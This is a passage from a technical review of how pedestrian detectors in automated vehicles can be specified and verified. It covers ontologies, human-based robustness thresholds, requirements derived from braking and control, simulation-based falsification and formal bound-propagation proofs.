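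3. They gathered 1.3 million tweets that combined "pedestrian" with one of these words. Another program sorted the vocabulary of the tweets into 30 topics, which the researchers named by hand. One is "disabled person needing help to cross".
4. A parser extracted statements with a subject, a verb and an object from the tweets, such as "bus hit wheelchair".

The topics form the upper layer of the network. The lower layer has 78 terms, joined by 339 relations.

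To test whether the network was useful, the researchers looked for a term that it linked closely to pedestrians but that was missing from their training images, and chose "wheelchair". They added 608 pictures of wheelchair users and retrained a detector, YOLOv5. On 106 new pictures of wheelchair users, the detector's miss rate fell from 12.8 to 5.7 percent. Average precision rose from 24.9 to 93.4, but this exaggerates the gain, because the test's boxes enclosed the person and the wheelchair together, a convention that only the retrained detector had learned. On ordinary images, average precision stayed at 63.0.

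The experiment is good evidence that filling a known gap helps, but weaker evidence that mining tweets is a useful way to find one, because the EuroCity Persons label guide had included wheelchairs since 2018.

A second study, *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification* (Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues, 2022), added images as a source. A program described 52,010 images from five datasets as relations, such as "woman wearing shorts", and the researchers counted the relations found in only one dataset. EuroCity Persons had 231 of these, while CityPersons, a smaller set of street scenes, had 9. The counts partly reflect dataset size, but they show that each dataset lacks relations found in others. They cannot show that the five together are complete.

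Next, the researchers looked for relations that were missing from CityPersons and took 2,797 images that showed them from the other four datasets. They call this semantic augmentation. They put 1,992 of the images into the training set and kept the rest for validation and testing. The table gives the average precision of two detectors on the test images:

| Training data | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
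|---|---|---|
| CityPersons only | 30 | 15 |
| CityPersons plus images chosen with the ontology | 39 | 27 |
| CityPersons plus as many random images | not reported | 25 |

The last row is the most important, because adding random images from the same sources produced 10 points of YOLOv3's 12-point gain. The other two points may be due to the ontology, but a difference that small between single training runs could be chance. The test also favoured both kinds of augmentation, because 395 of its 841 images came from the datasets that had supplied the extra training images.

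Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, automated most of the process and reported that three driving datasets lacked 48 percent of the topics related to pedestrians. Some of the missing topics matter, such as people with walking disabilities, but others are mistakes. One topic, which contains the words "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion", is almost certainly about random walks in mathematics, but the researchers took it to describe people who walk randomly. Another, which contains "Linux" and two frameworks for writing device drivers, ended up under communication systems in cars.

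The 48 percent therefore mixes gaps in the datasets with errors in the ontology, and may also include failures of the program that described the images. *CADE* lists walking disabilities as missing from all three datasets, but one of them, EuroCity Persons, has a label for wheelchair users. The paper mentions malignant lung tumours as another concept that is hard to specify, but its experiments cover only pedestrians and cars.

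Even without such errors, a mined ontology records which things people mention or photograph together, which does not settle what belongs to the category. The 2022 ontology includes "pedestrian riding motorcycle", which Czarnecki and Salay's definition excludes. We also cannot use the ontology to decide whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian, because people write about scooters and pedestrians together whether or not scooter riders count as pedestrians.

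Barzamini and colleagues can answer that they never claimed to have a complete definition, and that a checklist for training data does not need one. Somebody loses a few minutes to each wrong entry, but the list may also reveal a group of people missing from the detector's training data. This defence is fair as long as a person reviews the list, but it would not justify a safety claim that a dataset is adequate because it covers every topic on the list.

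### Defining the terms of traffic

An ontology can also be the work of experts who decide what each term means. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, present one for city traffic, written in a description logic. In such a logic, a concept is a set of individuals, and new concepts are combinations of existing ones. For example:

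Non_Moving_Dynamical_Object ≡ Dynamical_Object ⊓ ∃has_velocity.{0.0}

The symbol ≡ means "is the same set as", ⊓ means "and", and the last part refers to everything with a velocity of zero. A program called a reasoner can identify which vehicles in a traffic recording belong to the set. It can also check whether two definitions contradict each other, or whether every occluded pedestrian is also an occluded road user.

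The researchers choose their concepts by first collecting factors associated with a higher risk of accidents, such as occlusion, or children near a kindergarten at pick-up time. They then add the concepts needed to state each factor. This gives developers a reason for every decision about which concepts to distinguish, including whether to separate personal mobility devices from bicycles.

A shared vocabulary matters because a safety case combines numbers from different sources. Westhofen and colleagues point out that if a safety case relies on a miss rate for pedestrians, everything else in it must use "pedestrian" exactly as the annotators of the test data did. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people on foot and 40 people in wheelchairs or on scooters, and the detector misses 50 of those on foot and 30 of the others. The miss rate is 5 percent if only people on foot count as pedestrians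 and 7.7 percent if everyone does. A safety team might multiply the 5 percent by a pedestrian count from drone footage that includes everyone. It would then expect 52 misses for every 1,040 people when the true number is 80, because the rate and the count, though each correct, use different definitions of "pedestrian".

Description logic also makes an open-world assumption, which means that a statement is not considered false just because it cannot be proved. Suppose a detector misses someone in a carnival costume because of their odd shape. The reasoner cannot prove that a road user is present, but it does not infer that the road is empty, as a braking program would if it treated an empty list of objects as an empty road.

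Formal definitions have to end in basic concepts, which the logic does not define in terms of pixels. Westhofen and colleagues require these concepts to be measurable in the data or derivable from it, with a definition in ordinary language to help people observe them correctly. Velocity is easy to measure, but the definition of "pedestrian" ultimately depends on a label guide and the people who apply it.

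Their argument that the ontology will eventually be complete is also open to doubt. They assume that there are finitely many dangerous factors and that each leaves a recognisable trace in data. The team would know it was nearly finished when unexplained near-accidents became rare. But Poddey and colleagues describe the road as an environment with infinitely many characteristics, some of them new, which counts against the first assumption. An incomplete ontology can still prevent the mistake in the drone example, since that requires only that everyone uses the same definition.

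### If a person can still see it

If people can still recognise a car through frost on a windscreen, one can require a detector to do so as well, without defining "car". Hu, Salay and Czarnecki (2020) suggested this approach in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* and tried it on an object detector. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turned it into requirements that a program can check. These are robustness properties, which require the output to stay the same, or stay correct, under a defined set of changes to the input. Researchers usually restrict such properties to changes that are almost invisible, but here experiments with people determine how large the changes may be.

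This needs a scale that works for frost, blur and noise alike. The researchers start from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality that is 1 for a perfect copy and approaches 0 as the image degrades. For an original image x and a changed version x′, they define the visual change as

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

They set Δv to 0 if people could not see the change or if it improved the image. The two requirements then compare a system's performance on changed images with its performance on nearly or completely unchanged ones:

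- Correctness-preservation: for changes up to a threshold t_c, the system must be at least as accurate as on the original images.
- Prediction-preservation: for changes up to a threshold t_p, the system must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for the very smallest changes.

Prediction-preservation requires no ground truth, because it compares the system's answers only with one another.

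To find the thresholds, the researchers showed images to about 2,000 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to help select eight kinds of change: brightness, contrast, frost, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two alterations of colour. For each kind, five people judged each of 1,000 changed images, and five judged each original. Nobody saw two versions of the same image. The threshold is the point on the scale at which people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount.

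| Change | t_c (accuracy drops) | t_p (answers change) |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a system must therefore stay as accurate as on clear images up to a visual change of 0.84, and keep its answers stable up to 0.91. The two thresholds for contrast are far apart, which can happen when some people switch from a right answer to a wrong one and others switch the opposite way. Many answers then change, but accuracy stays much the same.

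Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. But a classifier could fail even if it lost little accuracy. With Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell from 99.53 to 99.08 percent, a drop of 0.45 percentage points. The estimate of this drop had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, but the sum was 1.45. With that much spread, ResNet50 would have had to be a full point more accurate on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which was impossible because it already classified about 99.5 percent of the clean ones correctly.

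The drops were between 0.1 and about 0.5 points on ordinary photographs, and between 0.8 and 8 points on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, blurry images. The requirements also exposed a weakness that an existing benchmark had not. The model that ranked first on the benchmark for Gaussian noise came second to last in keeping its answers stable.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* to cover 14 kinds of change and the full range from an untouched image to one with nothing visible. They found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had suggested. They also found that some kinds of change affect people in similar ways, which could make future experiments cheaper.

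The thresholds apply only to the kind of image that produced them. For frost, t_c was 0.84 on the photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras. This is practical, because testing one kind of change required 5,000 judgements of changed images at 0.2 seconds each, or 1,000 seconds of viewing.

A more serious limitation is that both requirements compare a system's results on altered images only with its own results on the originals. In an example from the paper, ResNet50 recognises one of three cars in the original images and a third of the cars in the brightened ones, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. Similarly, a detector that misses every wheelchair user in both clear weather and frost has preserved its predictions. The requirements don't cover the variety of people who may appear in an image, and the experiment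 was about cars.

Developers can fill part of this gap by adding a maximum miss rate on clear images, measured separately for each group of people. They would need labels to measure this, so they would again have to decide who counts as a pedestrian. The human standard is still useful because it replaces an arbitrary limit on frost or blur with a measured one.

### A mannequin in the pedestrian's place

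The track tests in NHTSA's braking rule use mannequins of an adult and a child. Two laboratories can buy the same mannequin and should then agree on whether a car passes, a level of agreement that no written definition of a pedestrian has achieved.

The tests leave out anyone who does not resemble the mannequins, such as a wheelchair user or someone who has fallen in the road. A carmaker could also pass by training its detector on pictures of the mannequins, without making it any better at detecting people.

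A test target can even contradict a label guide. Waymo tells its annotators not to label mannequins, so reporting NHTSA's mannequin as a pedestrian would be correct on the test track but count as a false detection in Waymo's data. A detector that had learned Waymo's rule perfectly would not report the mannequin as a pedestrian, and the car would have to stop for it as an obstacle of unknown type.

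The best defence of the mannequin tests is that they set an exact minimum within a rule that also requires the system to brake for pedestrians, in the ordinary sense of the word. This broader requirement covers people whom no test mannequin represents. A car that stopped for the mannequins but hit wheelchair users would pass the tests but fail the broader requirement.

### Specifying only part of the concept

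The 2021 study by Barzamini and colleagues argues for partial specifications, which state some things about a concept exactly and leave the rest open. The logic is simple. Let S be a condition that is sufficient for being a pedestrian and N one that is necessary:

if S(x), then x is a pedestrian; if x is a pedestrian, then N(x).

Engineers can check a detector against both conditions without knowing where the category's boundary lies between them. For S, they might choose "an adult walking over a zebra crossing, fully visible in daylight". Every label guide counts this person as a pedestrian, so a detector that misses them is wrong whichever guide its developers used. The mannequin tests are similar, but use a device in place of such a person.

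N is useful for finding false or distorted reports. Westhofen and colleagues want their ontology to answer, among other questions, whether a pedestrian moving at 40 km/h is consistent with what it contains about the world. If N includes a speed limit below 40 km/h, a program can flag such a report as soon as it appears. The check does not show whether the category or the speed is wrong, but either error could mislead the braking system.

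Even these conditions depend on how people use the word "pedestrian". A maximum speed that holds for people on foot may not hold for Waymo's pedestrians, who include skateboarders going downhill. The team has to decide what "pedestrian" means before it writes N, much as it does before it calculates a miss rate.

The main objection to partial specifications is that the dangerous cases may be among those left unspecified. A detector could find every adult on a zebra crossing, never report an impossible speed, and still miss a child half hidden by a parked car. Meeting the conditions is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient. The conditions do identify errors that nobody can excuse by disputing the definition of a pedestrian. Definitions disagree about scooter riders, but designers of an emergency brake may not have to settle the dispute, because the brake should stop the car for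 the rider under either label.

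## Can requirements on perception be derived from what the vehicle must do?

Engineers can avoid some disputes over labels by starting from a requirement on the car, such as not hitting anyone, and working out what the detector has to report. This follows Seshia and colleagues' advice to specify the whole vehicle. The approach gives exact requirements for distances, delays and missed frames, but somebody still has to say who must not be hit and label those people in the test data.

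### Working back from the brake

The weakest precondition of a program, for a given goal, is the set of all starting points from which the program reaches the goal. If a program adds 3 to a number and the result must be at least 10, the weakest precondition is that the number is at least 7. Rueß and Burton apply this idea to a car. The program is the controller, which decides when to brake, and its starting point is the description of the street that perception supplies. They require that

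for every x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

Here x is the real state of the car and the street, S is the set of safe states, and wp(controller)(S) is the set of descriptions from which the controller keeps the car in S.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond to a report of a person ahead and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

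d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres

Perception must therefore report a person in the car's path while they are at least 21 metres away. At 70 km/h the distance is 37 metres. At 50 km/h on a wet road, where the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared, it is 31 metres. Measurement errors add to these figures. If perception may overstate distances by 10 percent, the controller has to brake at a reported distance of 23 metres.

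Perception also has to report people up to 3.5 metres to either side of the car's path, because the car takes 2.5 seconds to stop and someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.5 metres in that time. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a similar derivation by Ye and Wang, who used the geometry of a freeway entrance to calculate the ranges and angles a car's sensors must cover.

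Sometimes perception cannot prevent a collision. If a person steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at 32 km/h even if perception reports them immediately. The car was already in an unsafe state before the person appeared, and the remedy is to pass the van at no more than 41 km/h.

Read literally, the formula would pass a detector that always reports an empty road, because driving on is a safe response to an empty road and "empty road" therefore counts as an acceptable description. The set of acceptable descriptions has to depend on the real state x. With a person 21 metres ahead, it would exclude "empty road" but include "pedestrian at 21 metres", "cyclist at 21 metres" and "unknown obstacle at 21 metres", provided that the controller brakes equally hard for all three.

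Rueß and Burton also consider what happens when a company replaces the controller. The analysis of perception remains valid if the new controller is safe for every description that the old one was safe for. As printed, their condition is reversed and would allow a new controller that is safe for fewer descriptions. They call their proposals initial ideas that still need testing on real systems.

### How many frames may the detector miss?

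*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, points out that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing a distant one may be harmless. If a person is visible from 40 metres, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach the 21-metre limit from the braking calculation, which is 14 frames at ten per second. If the tracker needs five consistent frames, the detector can miss the first nine.

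Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, worked out such a limit for a longer approach. Their car drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle and brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, to stop five metres short of it. This takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames. They reasoned backwards:

1. If something interrupts the braking, the car can make up for it by braking harder later, at up to 8 metres per second squared. A collision is possible only if the interruptions add up to at least 1.97 seconds.
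2. The controller interrupts braking when the tracker loses the vehicle ahead.
3. The tracker can bridge gaps in the detections but never adds new ones, so it loses the vehicle in no more frames than the detector does.

Fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames therefore cannot cause a crash, whatever their order. The calculation ignores reaction delays and errors in measured distance and speed. It is also a worst case, because the effect of the misses depends on when they occur. In one of the paper's examples, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment does the same.

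A detector with a 10 percent miss rate would miss 15 of the 150 frames on average. If its misses were independent, it would miss 19 or more frames in about 17 percent of approaches. Few of these approaches would end in a crash, because scattered misses do much less harm than a long run of consecutive misses.

The backward reasoning stops at the detector. Czarnecki and Kuwajima can reason backward through the controller and the tracker because these are conventional programs whose logic engineers can inspect. They consider it infeasible to derive which images would make a neural network miss the vehicle 19 times, so they estimate the probability of those misses by testing. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) still describes the step from a goal such as object classification to a pixel-level specification as "a major open issue".

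### A wrong label or no label

Salay and colleagues proposed a measure called incurred severity for comparing the consequences of perception errors. As Hoss and colleagues describe it, one takes the action the car would choose from the reported scene and the action it would choose from the true scene, and compares the worst harm that each could cause:

incurred severity = worst harm from the action based on the report − worst harm from the action based on the truth

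Suppose a person is standing 21 metres ahead of the car in the braking example. The controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a pedestrian but only at 5 for a cyclist, because it assumes that a cyclist will ride on. With impact speed as a simple stand-in for harm, the results are:

| Report | Braking (m/s²) | Incurred severity (km/h at impact) |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 7 | 0 |
| cyclist | 5 | 26 |
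| nothing | 0 | 50 |

Mistaking the pedestrian for a cyclist does less harm than missing them, and it would do none if the controller braked equally hard for both. The published measure covers only wrong labels, and Salay and colleagues left missed objects to future work, so the last row extends the measure.

The ranking depends on the controller. In the Tempe crash, labeling the woman a "bicycle" was about as harmful as failing to detect her, because the software expected her to stay in the next lane. Engineers have to recalculate incurred severity whenever the controller changes.

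In a later proposal, Salay and colleagues avoid this dependence by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for which actions are safe in a given scene. Perception passes if every action the rules allow for the reported scene is also allowed for the true one. The method can also handle imprecise reports. If perception places a pedestrian between 29 and 31 metres away with 95 percent confidence, the car may take only actions that are safe for every distance in that range. The action is then safe with at least 95 percent probability, as long as the confidence figure is correct.

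Scoring detectors by their effect on driving can change which one looks best. Hoss and colleagues report that the entries to the nuScenes detection challenge would rank quite differently if the organisers scored them by comparing a planner's response to the detected objects with its response to the true ones, instead of by average precision.

### Searching for scenes that cause failures

Engineers can also run the whole car in a simulator and look for scenes in which it breaks a requirement. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this. The user supplies the system, a requirement on its behaviour, and a list of scene features that may vary, such as the positions and colours of cars. VerifAI picks values for the features, runs the simulation and scores how close the system came to breaking the requirement. Some of its search methods use these scores to choose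 the next scene. Because the search varies a handful of features instead of 1.8 million pixel values, the failures it finds are scenes that could plausibly occur.

In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the simulated car was supposed to start changing lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The search found that the network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the simulated car started changing lanes too late and crashed. Nobody had to define a traffic cone in pixels, because the requirement concerned distances and lane changes.

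Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. Its neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle, and a conventional controller steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started it up to 8 metres away, so the researchers used a weaker requirement:

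◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the cross-track error, the distance from the centreline in metres. The diamond with its interval means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds", and the square means "from then on". The aircraft must therefore come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay that close until the 30-second run ends.

TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55 percent of about 4,000 runs, and in 9 percent it left the runway. The researchers then looked for causes:

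- It veered off where another runway crossed and the usual markings were obscured.
- It was erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. With shadows switched off in the simulator, these fluctuations disappeared.
- When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values, every failed run they repeated met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller.

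After retraining on more varied images, the best version met the requirement in 83 percent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 percent, but it still handled the crossing badly.

The simulator drew the shadow for the chosen time of day and weather, although nobody had listed it as a feature, so a search can find causes that its users did not think of. But a wheelchair user will not appear in a simulated street unless somebody adds one. TaxiNet is also an easier case than a pedestrian detector, because its network outputs two measurable quantities and has no object categories. For either system, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

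### Contracts between perception and control

A perception contract replaces the neural network, for the purposes of a proof, with a statement of the range of outputs it may give in each real situation. According to Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's actual output lies within the stated range.
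- Correctness: whichever output in that range the controller receives, it keeps the vehicle safe.

For example, a contract might state that the reported distance to the vehicle ahead is always within 2 metres of the true distance. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of braking, without images. They can check conformance only on data, because the network and its dependence on light and weather are too complex for a proof. Researchers have used such contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight.

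Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the car is driving. Under the example contract, a reported distance of 32 metres means the true distance is between 30 and 34 metres, and the controller acts on 30, the most dangerous possibility. In practice, they train a second network to estimate the range of possible states. They tested this in simulation on cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. In 45 scenarios, perception errors had led the original system to break its safety requirement. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the corrected trips took 2.8 percent longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to states that the estimated range did not cover.

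*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes a similar approach. It treats perception's output as the true value plus an error, so a safety proof needs only a limit on the error. It obtains limits by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on known examples to set a range that should contain a new error with a chosen probability, provided the new situation resembles the examples. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that one earlier approach, which replaced the vision system with a simpler stand-in, lacked a formal guarantee connecting actual perception errors to safety.

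These methods suit quantities such as distance or lane position. A missed pedestrian is harder to handle because the detector outputs "nothing" rather than a slightly wrong number. If the contract allows "nothing" when a person is 21 metres ahead, no ordinary controller can satisfy correctness. If the contract forbids it, correctness can be proved, but conformance fails whenever the detector misses someone at that distance, so engineers still have to measure the miss rate.

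### Requirements over a stream of detections

The taxiing formula describes one quantity over time. A camera on a street may show three people in one frame and five in the next. *PerceMon* (2021), a paper on monitoring perception, explains that ordinary temporal logics can describe a fixed number of objects but not an arbitrary number per frame. Timed quality temporal logic was designed for perception data. A formula in this logic can refer to every object in a frame, mark the time of that frame, and compare it with later ones. In simplified notation, a requirement might read:

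always, for every object i in frame t: if score(i, t) ≥ 0.7, then class(i, t′) = class(i, t) for every frame t′ from t + 1 to t + 5

This formula requires an object to keep its category for the next five frames whenever the detector assigns that category with a score of at least 0.7. A practical version would need an exception for objects that leave the view. The formula can catch faults like the repeated changes between "vehicle" and "other" in Tempe if the tracker keeps the same identifier for the object and the scores are high enough.

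*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces spatio-temporal perception logic, which adds reasoning about regions of space. For instance, a formula can require a pedestrian's box to overlap with the same pedestrian's box in the previous frame, which rules out a detected position that jumps across the road in a tenth of a second. The logic's design balances what formulas can express against how much computation it takes to check them.

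As with prediction-preservation, a program can check both requirements without ground truth, but a detector that consistently labels a person as a signpost satisfies them.

### Asking the planner where an object would matter

A planner, the program that chooses the car's next action, can also show where a missed object would matter. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, published in November, use this to decide which parts of a camera image deserve a closer look:

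1. A detector scans a low-resolution copy of the image, and the planner chooses an action.
2. The program inserts a hypothetical object at many positions in turn and records where it would change the action.
3. The detector examines those parts of the image at higher resolution, along with the detections on which the current action depends.
4. The program updates the scene and repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to examine.

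The main planner either keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard. It brakes hard if stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least 3.5 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, it therefore brakes hard for a stationary object up to 28 metres ahead. If the car is already slowing down, an unseen object beyond that distance would not change the action, so the program does not look for one there.

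On three driving datasets, the method led to the same action as examining the whole image at the higher resolution in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames, with about a quarter of the pixels. Pham and colleagues prove that the action is always the same under four conditions. Two concern the planner:

- Unseen objects that would not change the action one at a time must not change it together.
- The action must not depend on detections that the program has left unchecked.

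These hold exactly for certain planners, including the simple braking one. The other two require that the detector find the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, and that the crops contain every object that could change the action. These two hold only approximately on real images, and the program does not check them while the car is driving.

Even if all four conditions held, the proof would guarantee only that the car acts as it would with the higher-resolution detector, which may also miss people. The method found only 24 to 45 percent, depending on the dataset, of the pedestrians and cyclists who required braking and whom the first scan had missed.

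The method also misses anything the planner fails to account for. The braking planner considers only objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path, so a person on the kerb who is about to step out does not change its action. Probing Uber's 2018 software with an unidentified object in the next lane would have suggested that objects in that lane did not matter.

### What still has to be defined

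Even a requirement such as "do not hit any object", which doesn't mention pedestrians, needs a way to separate the objects a car must not hit from those it may, because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag endangers the people behind it. Waymo's software seems to have used a "damage score" for this, and one of its cars hit a utility pole whose score was too low.

The harm from a collision also depends on what the car hits. Czarnecki and Kuwajima put impacts of up to 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h) in the lowest severity class, but their classes describe injuries to belted front-seat occupants and do not apply to pedestrians. To set a limit for collisions with people, engineers must specify which obstacles are people. Categories also matter for predicting movement, because in the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop, a walker covers 3.5 metres and a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second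 covers about 12.

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, tried to derive object categories from what a car must do. They went through the German road traffic regulations, listed the car's duties towards each kind of object, and merged kinds with identical duties. This gave 39 categories, including one for objects towards which the car has no duties. They added six more for differences in how likely or severe a collision would be, and then others to help with perception and labelling. The resulting categories only partly matched those in common driving datasets.

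This method gives a reason for each distinction. Trees and walls can share a legal category, while pedestrians need their own because cars must let them cross at pedestrian crossings. The method also shows that some errors are worse in one direction. For example, mistaking a child for a dog may be more dangerous than the reverse. But the regulations already use the word "pedestrian", so the derivation explains why the car needs the category without giving a test for who belongs to it.

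Ground truth is also still necessary, because measuring incurred severity and checking that a detector conforms to its contract both require comparing the reported scene with the true one. A simulator stores the true positions of its objects, but for recorded drives the positions usually come from boxes drawn by people. The labels of the nuScenes detection task leave out wheelchair users, so if engineers treated those labels as the true scene, a detector could miss a wheelchair user 21 metres ahead and still have an incurred severity of zero.

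## What can be proved mathematically about an object detector?

Engineers can avoid part of the labelling problem by proving that a detector's answer stays the same for every image in an exactly defined region around one labelled image. Current tools can do this for small detectors and small regions. Researchers have also proved properties of detectors for scenes described by quantities such as the camera's position and angle, but only for very simple images or flat objects.

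### Local robustness

A local robustness property concerns one image x₀ and a limit ε on how far each pixel value may change. For a network f, it reads:

for every image x: if every pixel value of x is within ε of its value in x₀, then f(x) = f(x₀)

This property has the form that engineers want for a specification, and both of its conditions are exact. The first is a list of inequalities between numbers, and the second compares two outputs. If someone has confirmed that x₀ shows a pedestrian and that the detector reports them, the property guarantees that the detector also reports them in every other image in the region, so nobody has to describe what other pedestrians look like.

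Even a small ε covers a huge number of images. If each of the 1.8 million values in a camera frame may rise by 1, fall by 1 or stay the same, the frame has up to 3^1,800,000 variants, a number with more than 850,000 digits.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues also define a global version, in which any two images within ε of each other must get the same answer. They call it intractable to verify, and a useful detector could not satisfy it. A series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road, so the detector would have to give the same answer for both.

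### Calculating bounds

Suppose a network computes a pedestrian score from two pixel values, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

score = 2a − b + 0.5

It reports a pedestrian if the score is above 1. In the original image a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, so the score is 1.5. With an ε of 0.1, a can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8 and b anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, and highest in the opposite case:

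- lowest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2
- highest: 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8

The score is always above 1, so the decision cannot change. Two calculations cover infinitely many combinations of a and b. This method is called bound propagation. In a larger network, a program repeats it layer by layer, using the bounds on one layer's outputs as the input ranges for the next.

Bounds of this kind are always valid but can be too wide to prove anything. Most networks contain a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Consider a second network with the same inputs, which reports a pedestrian if its score is above 0:

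h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1.1)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.05

Since a + b lies between 0.9 and 1.3, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. From these ranges alone, the score could be as low as 0 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, which would mean a missed pedestrian. A negative score is impossible because h₁ is never smaller than h₂, but the separate ranges do not capture this relationship.

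Branch-and-bound solves the problem by splitting the region into cases and calculating bounds for each:

- If a + b is at most 1.1, then h₂ is 0. Since h₁ is at least 0, the score is at least 0.05.
- If a + b is more than 1.1, both ReLUs leave their inputs alone, and the score is (a + b − 1) − (a + b − 1.1) + 0.05 = 0.15.

The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. In the second case, the program has to keep the bounds as formulas in a and b so that the shared terms cancel, because plain ranges would still be too wide.

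If a case remains undecided, the program splits it again. Each round can double the number of cases, so 40 rounds could produce about a trillion. Many cases end early in practice, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. A verification tool therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit.

### From scores to boxes

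A detector also outputs box coordinates, so a proof about it may need a lower bound on intersection over union. *COMMIT* (2024), a paper on systems that combine several sensors, computes this bound by dividing the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union.

Suppose a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. Bound propagation shows that three edges of the predicted box are exactly right, while the left edge may be up to 16 pixels off in either direction. Dividing the smallest possible intersection, 2,400 square pixels, by the largest possible union, 5,600, gives a lower bound of 0.43 on intersection over union. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the proof fails, even though every possible box would pass. The ratio is 2,400/4,000, or 0.6, if the left edge is 16 pixels too far right, and 4,000/5,600, or 0.71, if it is 16 pixels too far left. The bound is too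 low because it combines the intersection of one box with the union of another.

*VerifIoU* (2024) compares two ways of calculating such bounds, one that bounds each arithmetic step separately and one that bounds the whole ratio as a single function. The second worked better overall on an industrial task, finding the box around a runway in an image. The method handles only a single box and does not yet cover non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one.

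Non-maximum suppression is one of three reasons that Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, give for the difficulty of obtaining guarantees for detectors. The others are the matching of boxes by overlap and the prediction of box coordinates. They tried a different approach, which is to limit how quickly a network's output can change with its input. A network g has Lipschitz constant L if

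‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

for every image x and every change δ, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If L is 1 and a pedestrian's score is 0.3 above the threshold, no change with a size below 0.3 can bring the score below it, and no search through cases is necessary.

Lébé and colleagues limited most layers of a detector in this way but left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, partly because nobody knows how well constrained networks can predict such quantities. Their detector therefore has no guarantee about its final boxes. But when the researchers trained it and an ordinary detector on images altered to cause errors, theirs resisted other kinds of attack better, with average precision up to 15 points higher.

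### The 2026 competition

Developers of verification tools compare them at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results from July. As in the previous year, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound and ran on graphics processors.

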